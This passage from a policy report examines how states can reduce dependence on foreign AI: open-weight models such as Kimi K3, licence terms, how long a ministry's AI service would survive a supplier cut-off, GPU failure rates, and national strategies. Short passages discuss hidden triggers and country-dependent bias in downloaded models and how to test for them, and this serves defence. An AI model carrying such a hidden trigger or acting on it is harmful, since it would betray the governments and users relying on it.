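CrowdStrike's result suggests that using a DeepSeek model only for writing code, as Albert API recommends, may not avoid the problem entirely, although CrowdStrike tested R1, which is an older model. A ministry could check its own model by sending it the same tasks with and without the name of its country. It would need about 400 requests of each kind to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in R1.

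Engineers who have the weights can reduce a bias once they have found it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors, and published the result. Engineers must know which subjects to include in such retraining, so it does not fix a trigger they have not discovered.

### A hedge against Washington or a dependence on Beijing?

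The case for open weights as insurance rests largely on the cost of the alternative, training a leading model at home, which is beyond almost every state. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. A state can instead download K3 for free and rent or buy the hardware to run it. The model will be some months behind the leading ones, but no foreign government can withdraw it.

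The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes the opposite view in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report concerns American companies, but its argument applies to any importer. The committees say Beijing is promoting cheap open models to create lasting dependence, and compare them to Huawei's network equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees add that models may be harder to trace than equipment, since a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product.

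The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while a copy of K3 can keep running without anything more from Moonshot. The committee's concern about the next version is more convincing. If a ministry builds its tools and staff training around Kimi and the releases stop, K3.1 Pro would be well over a year behind closed models within twelve months, even if those models improved no faster than now. The committee also wants America to build competing open models, but importers could come to depend on those in the same way.

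A state that switches from a hosted model to open weights therefore no longer depends on a supplier that can stop the service at any time, though the new supplier can still withhold future improvements. For most states that is a good exchange. They can make it safer by keeping tested models from more than one country, such as Ergo from the United States and Mistral's models from France, though some of these will be weaker.

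### Licences and future releases

The licence that Moonshot AI attached to K3 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge, with two main conditions:

- A company that sells access to the model, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

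Internal use is exempt, so a ministry's own letter assistant would need no agreement. It is less clear whether a state service that offered K3 to other public bodies through an API would need one. Those bodies might count as third parties, though a free public service might not count as commercial. A government planning such a service should get Moonshot's answer in writing. The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot withdraw permission, but it isn't expressly irrevocable either.

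Licence terms have tightened as the models have improved. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K2's July 2025 licence added only the display requirement to a standard open-source licence. Interconnected calculates that K3's revenue threshold applies to almost every cloud company that resells models. This could affect a state indirectly, because a ministry without its own GPUs would need one of those companies to run K3.

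Developers can also change what they release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. That is a reasonable precaution with a model anyone can download, but a national cybersecurity agency may want a model with hacking skills. Governments may also intervene. China's draft export controls would simplify licensing for open-source releases, yet the House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

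### Downloaded weights under the four tests

Downloaded weights give a state much better continuity than a hosted model. The assistant keeps working for as long as the state can run the hardware, though its knowledge becomes outdated and newer models surpass it.

A downloaded copy of a model is more useful for inspection than an API, even though nobody can understand a model by reading its weights. Engineers can scan the copy's internal activity, and because the copy never changes, they can repeat a test years later and be sure it is the same model. They still cannot prove that the model has no hidden trigger.

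A state can change how the model behaves without asking anyone, and share the result if the licence allows it. It cannot reproduce the original training, so for a substantially better model it must wait for the next release or train one itself.

Once the weights are on the state's own machines, neither the developer nor its government can alter them or read the queries. But anything harmful that the model learned before release comes with it. A state can limit the damage by giving the model only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that only summarises letters does not need to be able to send email. Code that a model writes should go through the same review as code from an unknown programmer.

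## How long would a national AI service run if foreign suppliers stopped?

A ministry with its own copy of a model still depends on logins, certificates, software fixes and hardware, each of which would last for a different length of time. Most estimates of how long an organisation could manage alone are guesses. In Bitkom's German survey *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* ("Europe's path to digital sovereignty", 2025), 57% of companies said they could survive for at most a year without digital imports. Suppliers' published expiry times and hardware failure records allow a more careful estimate for an AI service.

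The scenario below is an illustration, not a forecast. A health ministry runs an assistant in a data centre in its own country. Doctors log in to summarise patient letters, and the public can ask it questions on a website. One morning, every foreign supplier stops cooperating. The ministry has one of three designs:

- Hosted model: the ministry's program sends each question to a foreign company's model.
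- Foreign-run cloud: a model with open weights runs in the data centre, but a foreign company manages the cloud software from abroad.
- Owned machines: the ministry runs a model with open weights on its own servers, with its own login service and local mirrors of its software.

Suppliers refuse every new request, but they send no shutdown commands and revoke nothing they have already issued. Electricity, domestic networks and staff are unaffected. The ministry has no spare parts and no fallback model, and it ignores any licence terms that require it to delete installed software.

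### The first day

The hosted model fails at the next question, because the ministry has no copy to fall back on.

In the foreign-run cloud, the model keeps running, but doctors soon can't log in to it because their access tokens expire and the identity service abroad won't issue new ones. Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default, or up to 28 hours in programs that let Microsoft cancel them early. Microsoft says it could cancel these longer tokens almost immediately if it also closed the accounts.

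Tokens that lasted longer would give engineers more time but weaken security. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps the one-hour limit because the ministry could not end a stolen session until its token expired. A better solution is a domestic login service, which engineers could probably set up within days if they still had a local administrator's account.

### The first three months

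Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on servers in a customer's own building, must contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days, according to the company. If the connection were cut off for longer than that, existing virtual machines would keep running, but the customer couldn't create new ones.

Kubernetes on Azure Local has a harder limit. The parts of a cluster authenticate one another with internal certificates that last 30 days. Microsoft warns that once these expire, the cluster may stop working and the customer may have to delete and reinstall it. But the customer cannot create a new cluster while disconnected. The ministry could therefore lose its assistant around day 30, even though the model's weights would still be on its disks.

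A capable team could use that month to move the model to an ordinary virtual machine, or to wipe the servers and install open-source Kubernetes. Servers managed through Azure lose their identities after 45 to 90 days without contact, according to Microsoft's documentation for China, so if the dispute ended after three months, the ministry would probably have to register its servers again.

All this assumes that the ministry has the servers. In an ordinary cloud region the provider owns them too, and the assistant would probably stop on the first day.

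### When the website's certificate expires

The owned machines have had no trouble so far. Their first deadline is the certificate that lets browsers connect to the public website.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set the maximum lifetime of such certificates. (The forum is a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers.)

| Certificate issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left on a random day, if replaced only at expiry |
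|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

Before March 2026 the limit was 398 days, so a few older certificates will last until April 2027.

All four browser makers that voted on the schedule (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Among issuers, 25 voted for it, none voted against and five abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The supporters had good security reasons, because browsers can't reliably find out that an issuer has revoked a certificate, and a short lifetime limits how long a wrong or stolen one remains useful. But the same change will cut the time a website can keep working without its issuer by about three quarters.

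Doctors would be unaffected, because the ministry can install its own certificates on their computers.

### Unfixed security flaws

A flaw doesn't stop the assistant, so the ministry has to decide how much risk to accept. At the rate assumed earlier for a national mirror, the assistant's packages would need 50 urgent fixes a year. If these came at random, the chance of needing none in the first month would be about 2%.

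A service can need a fix without having been broken into. About three months after the AMI management-controller flaw was disclosed, CISA warned that attackers were using it, although they may have started earlier. An assistant on an internal network is also harder for attackers to reach than a public website.

Some fixes would still get through. People could repost open-source fixes, and a signed firmware update that arrived through a third country would normally install. The ministry would be in more trouble if Nvidia stopped publishing fixes for the ministry's generation of GPUs or tied them to particular customers.

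### Hardware over three years

The best-known record of GPU failures is now history. It comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model, which took 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from GPU memory. If each of the 148 had meant a lost GPU, the annual loss would have been:

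148 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 6.1%

A country with 10,000 GPUs and no spares would then have 10,000 × (1 − 0.061)³ left after three years, or about 8,280.

This is probably an overestimate, because most faults leave the GPU usable. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 918 Nvidia GPUs that ran models for users. That work is closer to the ministry's case than training is. In 18 weeks, the model software restarted 5,762 times. At least 4,443 of those restarts left the GPU intact, and it is unclear whether the rest did. The team recorded only three GPU faults that needed a reset.

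Other records also suggest that many failures don't destroy the GPU. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days among 504 B200s, which would be 22% a year if each had destroyed a GPU. But ten of them came with an error code, and Nvidia's standard remedy for all ten is a restart or reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs for 855 days. The most failure-prone component was the GPU System Processor, which runs Nvidia's signed management program, and rebooting the server cleared its errors. But the share of failures that a simple restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

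Meta's newer figures are also lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, faulty GPUs caused 50 and GPU memory caused 155. The estimates below assume eight GPUs per server and count every such interruption as a lost GPU.

| Meta's data | Annual loss | Left from 10,000 after three years |
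|---|---|---|
| 2024, faulty GPUs | 6.1% | 8,280 |
| 2024, faulty GPUs and memory | 9.1% | 7,520 |
| 2026, faulty GPUs | 0.8% | 9,770 |
| 2026, faulty GPUs and memory | 3.2% | 9,080 |

Meta achieved part of this improvement by quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. A state that could not buy replacements would be more reluctant to do that.

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs for a year and had 58 incidents. Eight needed a new part: five main processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU failure in 128 is again about 0.8%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be up to about 4%. The team had also tested the GPUs beforehand and removed the weak ones. The other seven parts still matter to a ministry, because a dead main processor can put all eight GPUs in a server out of use.

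*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor, which the ministry would no longer have. If those rates applied to servers and nobody could repair any of them, only 54% to 78% would be left after a year. Engineers could slow the loss by using parts from broken servers to repair others.

Planning for an annual GPU loss of 1% to 3% seems reasonable. Starting with 10% more GPUs than necessary would cover three years of losses at 3%. Losing one GPU only slows the service if each GPU holds its own copy of a small model such as gpt-oss-120b, but it may stop a large model that fills sixteen GPUs.

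### The change that buys the most time

A service stops when the first of its essential parts fails. If those parts would last *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, the service lasts min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …). If an assistant will lose its cluster certificates on day 30, spare GPUs won't keep it running longer.

| Design | How long it lasts | Change that buys the most time | What would stop it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Until the next question | A tested open model on the ministry's own server | The same limits as owned machines |
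| Foreign-run cloud | About an hour for doctors' logins, and about 30 days for the cluster | Cloud software and logins that work without outside contact | Licence renewal or an unfixed flaw |
| Owned machines | Up to 200 days for the public website, longer for doctors | An internal network with no link to the internet | Hardware losses, or a flaw that insiders could exploit |

For the foreign-run cloud, Microsoft offers a disconnected version of Azure Local. *Microsoft 365 Local and Azure Local Disconnected Released* notes that it lacks some usual services, such as virtual desktops. The licence also needs renewing, so a ministry should check the renewal date before relying on it.

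Moving the owned machines to an internal network would take the public website offline, but the website would lose its certificate anyway. Doctors could then use the assistant for years, though the risk from flaws and outdated medical knowledge would grow.

Older GPUs could provide a cheap reserve. Cao and colleagues put the price of their 128-GPU cluster at $22,000 in March 2026. The cluster produced about 1,500 tokens a second running a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 37,000 for a new eight-GPU server costing $600,000. It also used roughly forty times as much electricity per token as the new server, which would be wasteful for daily use but tolerable in an emergency.

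### Why separate layers fail together

Suppose the ministry owned its machines but its doctors still logged in through Microsoft. If Microsoft stopped providing the login service, within an hour or so nobody could use the GPUs or the model, even though both still worked. A second data centre would not help if it relied on the same service.

Encryption keys can have the same effect. The ministry might keep copies of its patient records in two buildings but hold the only key to both in a foreign cloud's key management service. If the provider cut off access, the ministry could not open either copy after it next restarted the servers.

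A shared jurisdiction is harder to notice, because the suppliers may be competitors. One American order could apply to Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and all the browser makers that voted on certificate lifetimes. Even a domestic certificate issuer might not keep the public website working. Chrome and Safari expect a new certificate to come with proof that public logs have recorded it, and American companies run most of those logs.

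*Connected → Disconnected Azure Local*, a guide to leaving Microsoft's cloud, lists the services a customer must replace: identity, management, monitoring, container registries, storage for secrets, and DNS. A ministry can look for other services it depends on by disconnecting a test copy of its assistant and moving the clock forward by 31 days, then by 201. Expired certificates should appear within minutes.

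### If only the updates stopped

No country is likely to lose every foreign supplier on the same day. Microsoft's known withdrawals affected one official, one company and one military unit, and the June 2026 order left Anthropic's older models available. A supplier state might instead forbid new software deliveries while letting existing services continue. A cloud service can meet the EU's SEAL-2 level despite that risk.

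In this milder case, tokens, check-ins and certificates would renew as usual, and the ministry could still buy spare parts. The hosted model, which failed first in the total cut-off, would be the least affected, because its provider would keep fixing its servers abroad and the ministry would have to maintain only the small program that sends the questions.

The foreign-run cloud would keep working, but the software in the building would gradually become less safe. The ministry with its own machines would have the most work, because it would be responsible for everything from the operating system to the program that runs the model. It might also be unable to adopt new models, which often need newer software.

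Patching the open-source packages looks manageable. If each of the 50 urgent fixes a year took two engineers a week, the ministry would need about two or three full-time staff, and fewer if it could copy fixes made abroad. More engineers would not help with GPU firmware, because updates need Nvidia's signature. The ministry's only options would be to keep vulnerable machines away from untrusted users and networks or take them out of service.

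## What have states done to reduce their dependence, and what did it cost?

Most governments that want to depend less on foreign AI have begun by buying computers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects involved infrastructure such as data centres.

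CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes about 90% of disclosed sovereign AI investment to the ten largest spenders, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they are better evidence of ambition than of results. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and American companies take part in about half of all infrastructure and model projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds a data centre to escape American clouds only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology.

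### What the indices leave out

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) records each project's hardware, location, budget and partners, but not who signs the firmware, who holds the boot keys, which compilers built the software or where its packages come from.

Other comparisons have similar gaps. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, compares countries across layers from minerals to regulation. It includes software frameworks but not firmware, signing keys or registries. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) covers energy, computing, chips, data, models and minerals.

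These omissions are understandable in studies of national capacity, especially as governments rarely publish who holds their keys, but they can make a project look more independent than it is. For example, the index's entry for A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model that South Korea's SK Telecom trained from scratch, names only Korean partners. Yet SK Telecom trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, so the work relied on firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and almost certainly on Nvidia's closed assembler. Since April 2026 the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37%, but the Korean example suggests that dependence may not have fallen as much.

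The indices can also leave out real gains. With a few engineers, a ministry can gain useful control by installing its own boot keys and keeping a mirror of its software packages, but its country's score would not change.

### Six national strategies

Most of the sums below come from Woodward and Rogoyski and from Tanner and colleagues. The figure for China's chip fund is from MERICS, a German research institute, and India's is from Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they show the scale of each effort but can't be used to rank them.

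| State | Main approach | Money announced | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Making every layer at home | €44.3 billion for the third state chip fund alone | Foreign chip-making machines and memory |
| EU | Procurement, regulation and shared computing | €200 billion target, including private money | Foreign chips and American clouds |
| UK | A few chosen strengths | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million for domestic firms and £1.1 billion for hardware, which may overlap | American chips and leading models |
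| India | Shared computing and language models | About $1.1 billion | Foreign chips and American clouds |
| Singapore | Using both American and Chinese models | About $52 million for its main language model project | Foreign chips and future model releases |
| United States | Several suppliers, and more production at home | $12 billion for a minerals stockpile | Taiwanese chip factories and Chinese minerals |

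### China

China has tried to replace more layers than any other state. DW reports that the government has put hundreds of billions of dollars into chip production since the United States tightened its export controls in 2022.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of China's AI chip market before those controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share was about 40% in 2025. It also cites a forecast that the share would fall to about 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50%. Both governments contributed to this shift, so the figures are weak evidence that buyers prefer Huawei's chips. Washington blocked sales of advanced Nvidia chips, and by the time it eased the ban, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones.

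Huawei also leads a market that is short of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

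China's best open models are only about three months behind the leading closed ones. One likely reason is that Chinese developers still have some access to Nvidia's chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but that Nvidia's are still the leading chips for training the most advanced models.

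China's spending has given its government authority over Huawei, which makes AI chips and their firmware. If Chinese engineers found a security hole in Huawei's Ascend chips, the government could order the company to fix it. The French government cannot order Nvidia to do the same. A shortage of foreign chipmaking machines and memory limits how many new chips China can make, but the chips already in use keep running.

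### The European Union

The EU's €200 billion programme, InvestAI, would help pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, even five would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site where SpaceX has about 550,000. Europe would have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

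Procurement has cost far less. The sovereign cloud contracts that the European Commission awarded in April 2026 are worth up to €180 million over six years. They give EU institutions mainly European-run services, though a foreign supplier could still stop the updates. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would extend this approach.

Regulation shifts much of the cost of reducing dependence to companies and their customers, so public budgets understate it. Tanner and colleagues note complaints that the EU's many digital laws raise costs and hold back innovation, and the Commission has proposed simplifying some of these laws. Tanner and colleagues also estimate that Europe imports over 80% of its technology, and a few cloud contracts will hardly change that share.

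### The United Kingdom and India

Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year of January 2025. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) Most of it is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 megawatts for a leading company's training cluster.

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model such as Kimi K3 and give ministries an independent view of its dangers, which few other states can do. This expertise helps Britain inspect models but not keep access to them, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". This seems too generous, because Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and a promise of access from Washington would not let British engineers repair the chips' firmware.

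India concentrates on sharing computers that few of its researchers could afford alone. By 2025 its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had pooled more than 38,000 GPUs, which start-ups and universities could rent for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The mission also supports Sarvam AI, whose largest model has 105 billion parameters; Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many. Sarvam trains its models on Indian languages for uses such as health care and education, so it matters less that they are smaller than the world's leading models.

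India now has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. It has gained models its own engineers can retrain, but Sacra notes that government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. The programme therefore protects India much better against foreign neglect of Indian languages than against being cut off by a foreign supplier.

### Singapore hedges with models

Singapore funds SEA-LION, a project to build AI that understands South-East Asian languages and has less of what its developers saw as a "West Coast American bias". The project adapts open-weight models from abroad, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. If companies in either the United States or China stopped publishing new models, it could continue with models from the other country.

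The same approach works less well for chips. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it cannot yet meet demand in China. Since November 2026, most buyers in Singapore have also needed an American licence for advanced chips. Singapore has little room for data centres, so companies increasingly serve it from Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Data centres there are subject to Malaysian law, and buyers need the same American licence.

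Even the UAE, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, accepted American conditions to get chips in large numbers. Under a 2024 partnership, the Emirati company G42 owns the infrastructure but Microsoft operates it.

### The United States as a dependent state

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026) on the use of AI by US national security agencies. In it, he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the newest models from several companies.

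The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It prohibits anyone from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

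A hosted model could hardly meet that standard. A contract can forbid the provider from switching the model off, but the provider could still do it. An agency that took the wording literally would need its own copy of the model on machines it controls. Other governments could use the same clause, but would find it harder to enforce against an American company, especially if the US government had ordered the company to break it.

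The United States also depends on foreign hardware. It imports nearly all its critical minerals, and Taiwan makes its most advanced chips. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US government has responded by taking a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, persuading the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to build in Arizona, and signing minerals agreements with allies. Many of those agreements are non-binding promises of future investment.

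### Is self-sufficiency affordable?

Supporters of self-sufficiency can argue that alliances change, while a domestic supplier remains under domestic law. Several governments have acted on this argument. Models trained from scratch now make up about 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index, because their sponsors fear losing access to foreign models.

The cost of training a leading model has risen by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, and two more years at that rate would multiply it by about 12. Matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, however, because better methods alone halve the computing power needed roughly every eight months, reducing it to one-eighth after two years. A mid-sized country can therefore afford to reproduce an old model, but keeping up with the newest ones would soon exhaust its budget.

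An older or smaller model may be good enough for some tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Relying on an older model would be much more dangerous for a cybersecurity agency facing attackers with newer ones. Reducing dependence on foreign chips is harder still, since Huawei remains years behind despite China's enormous spending.

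### Managed interdependence and the Galileo precedent

Tanner and colleagues argue that no state can control every layer, so governments should choose which dependencies to reduce and manage the rest with partners. They suggest four questions for each layer:

- Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
- Could policy improve the state's position within three to five years?
- Are there other suppliers or designs?
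- If foreign supply is unavoidable, can contracts or technical choices reduce the risk?

This approach saves money and keeps systems compatible. It also suits companies that sell across borders, and the report discloses that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC are among Brookings' donors. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the evidence from China and the United States supports its main claim.

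The approach depends on partners keeping their commitments. In February 2026, four months before the order against Anthropic, CNAS (2026) described countries hedging against the possibility that Washington would change the rules or restrict access.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows what duplicating an ally's service can cost. EU budgets for 2007 to 2027 set aside about €19.5 billion for Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that improves the accuracy of GPS. Russia and China also invested in their own systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the European, Russian and Chinese systems at tens of billions of dollars.

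Duplicating GPS was expensive, but it gave users a backup. Most modern phones use both GPS and Galileo, so when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, their owners could still use GPS. But Galileo began offering services only in 2016, about 14 years after European governments approved it. A navigation signal also stays useful for decades, while an AI model falls behind within months, so a European rival to the leading models would need large new investments every year. Galileo is therefore a better argument for building a modest backup than for trying to compete with the leading models.

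### Holding a bottleneck

A state can also try to make others depend on it, so that it can threaten to retaliate if another state cuts it off. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and processes nearly all of them. It used export controls on them to win concessions in its trade dispute with the United States.

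Very few states control a bottleneck in the supply chain. Tanner and colleagues call ASML an outlier even within the EU, and a government can't create another ASML in a few years. A state that has a bottleneck may also not be free to use it. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California, which gives Washington influence over where ASML sells them. Using a bottleneck also encourages customers to find alternatives, as the American minerals stockpile shows.

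Such a threat works slowly. If the United States cut off a hosted model, Dutch ministries would lose access immediately, while the Netherlands could only delay future chip factories in response. A bottleneck is therefore more useful for negotiating guarantees in advance than for responding to a cutoff.

### Guarantees, domestic machines, open weights and pooling

Woodward and Rogoyski combine several cheaper measures. They want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on domestic machines and share larger facilities with their neighbours. They give rough costs for a state that starts with little AI capacity:

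| Measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open model to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

This is the most practical plan for most states because its parts cover each other's weaknesses. If a guarantee fails, the domestic machines keep running, and if open models fall behind, the guarantee may still provide access to better ones. But the machines would normally contain American chips, so the plan protects a state much better against losing a model than against losing firmware updates.

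States save little money by sharing a GPU cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so ten states that split the cost equally would each pay $300 million to $500 million. Each would have the use of 10,000 GPUs on average, which it could have bought alone for about the same price. The main advantage of sharing is that all 100,000 can be used together to train one large model, but the members would have to agree on which model to train and where to put the cluster. Tanner and colleagues warn the EU against spreading its computers across every member state for political reasons, when a few sites with cheap power would work better.

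States that pool resources can also shut out a member. Britain helped to pay for Galileo and build its satellites, but lost access to the system's encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. In 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to plan a replacement, which it abandoned two years later. States that train a model together can avoid this by giving every member a copy of the weights, but a member that leaves cannot take its share of a data centre in another country.
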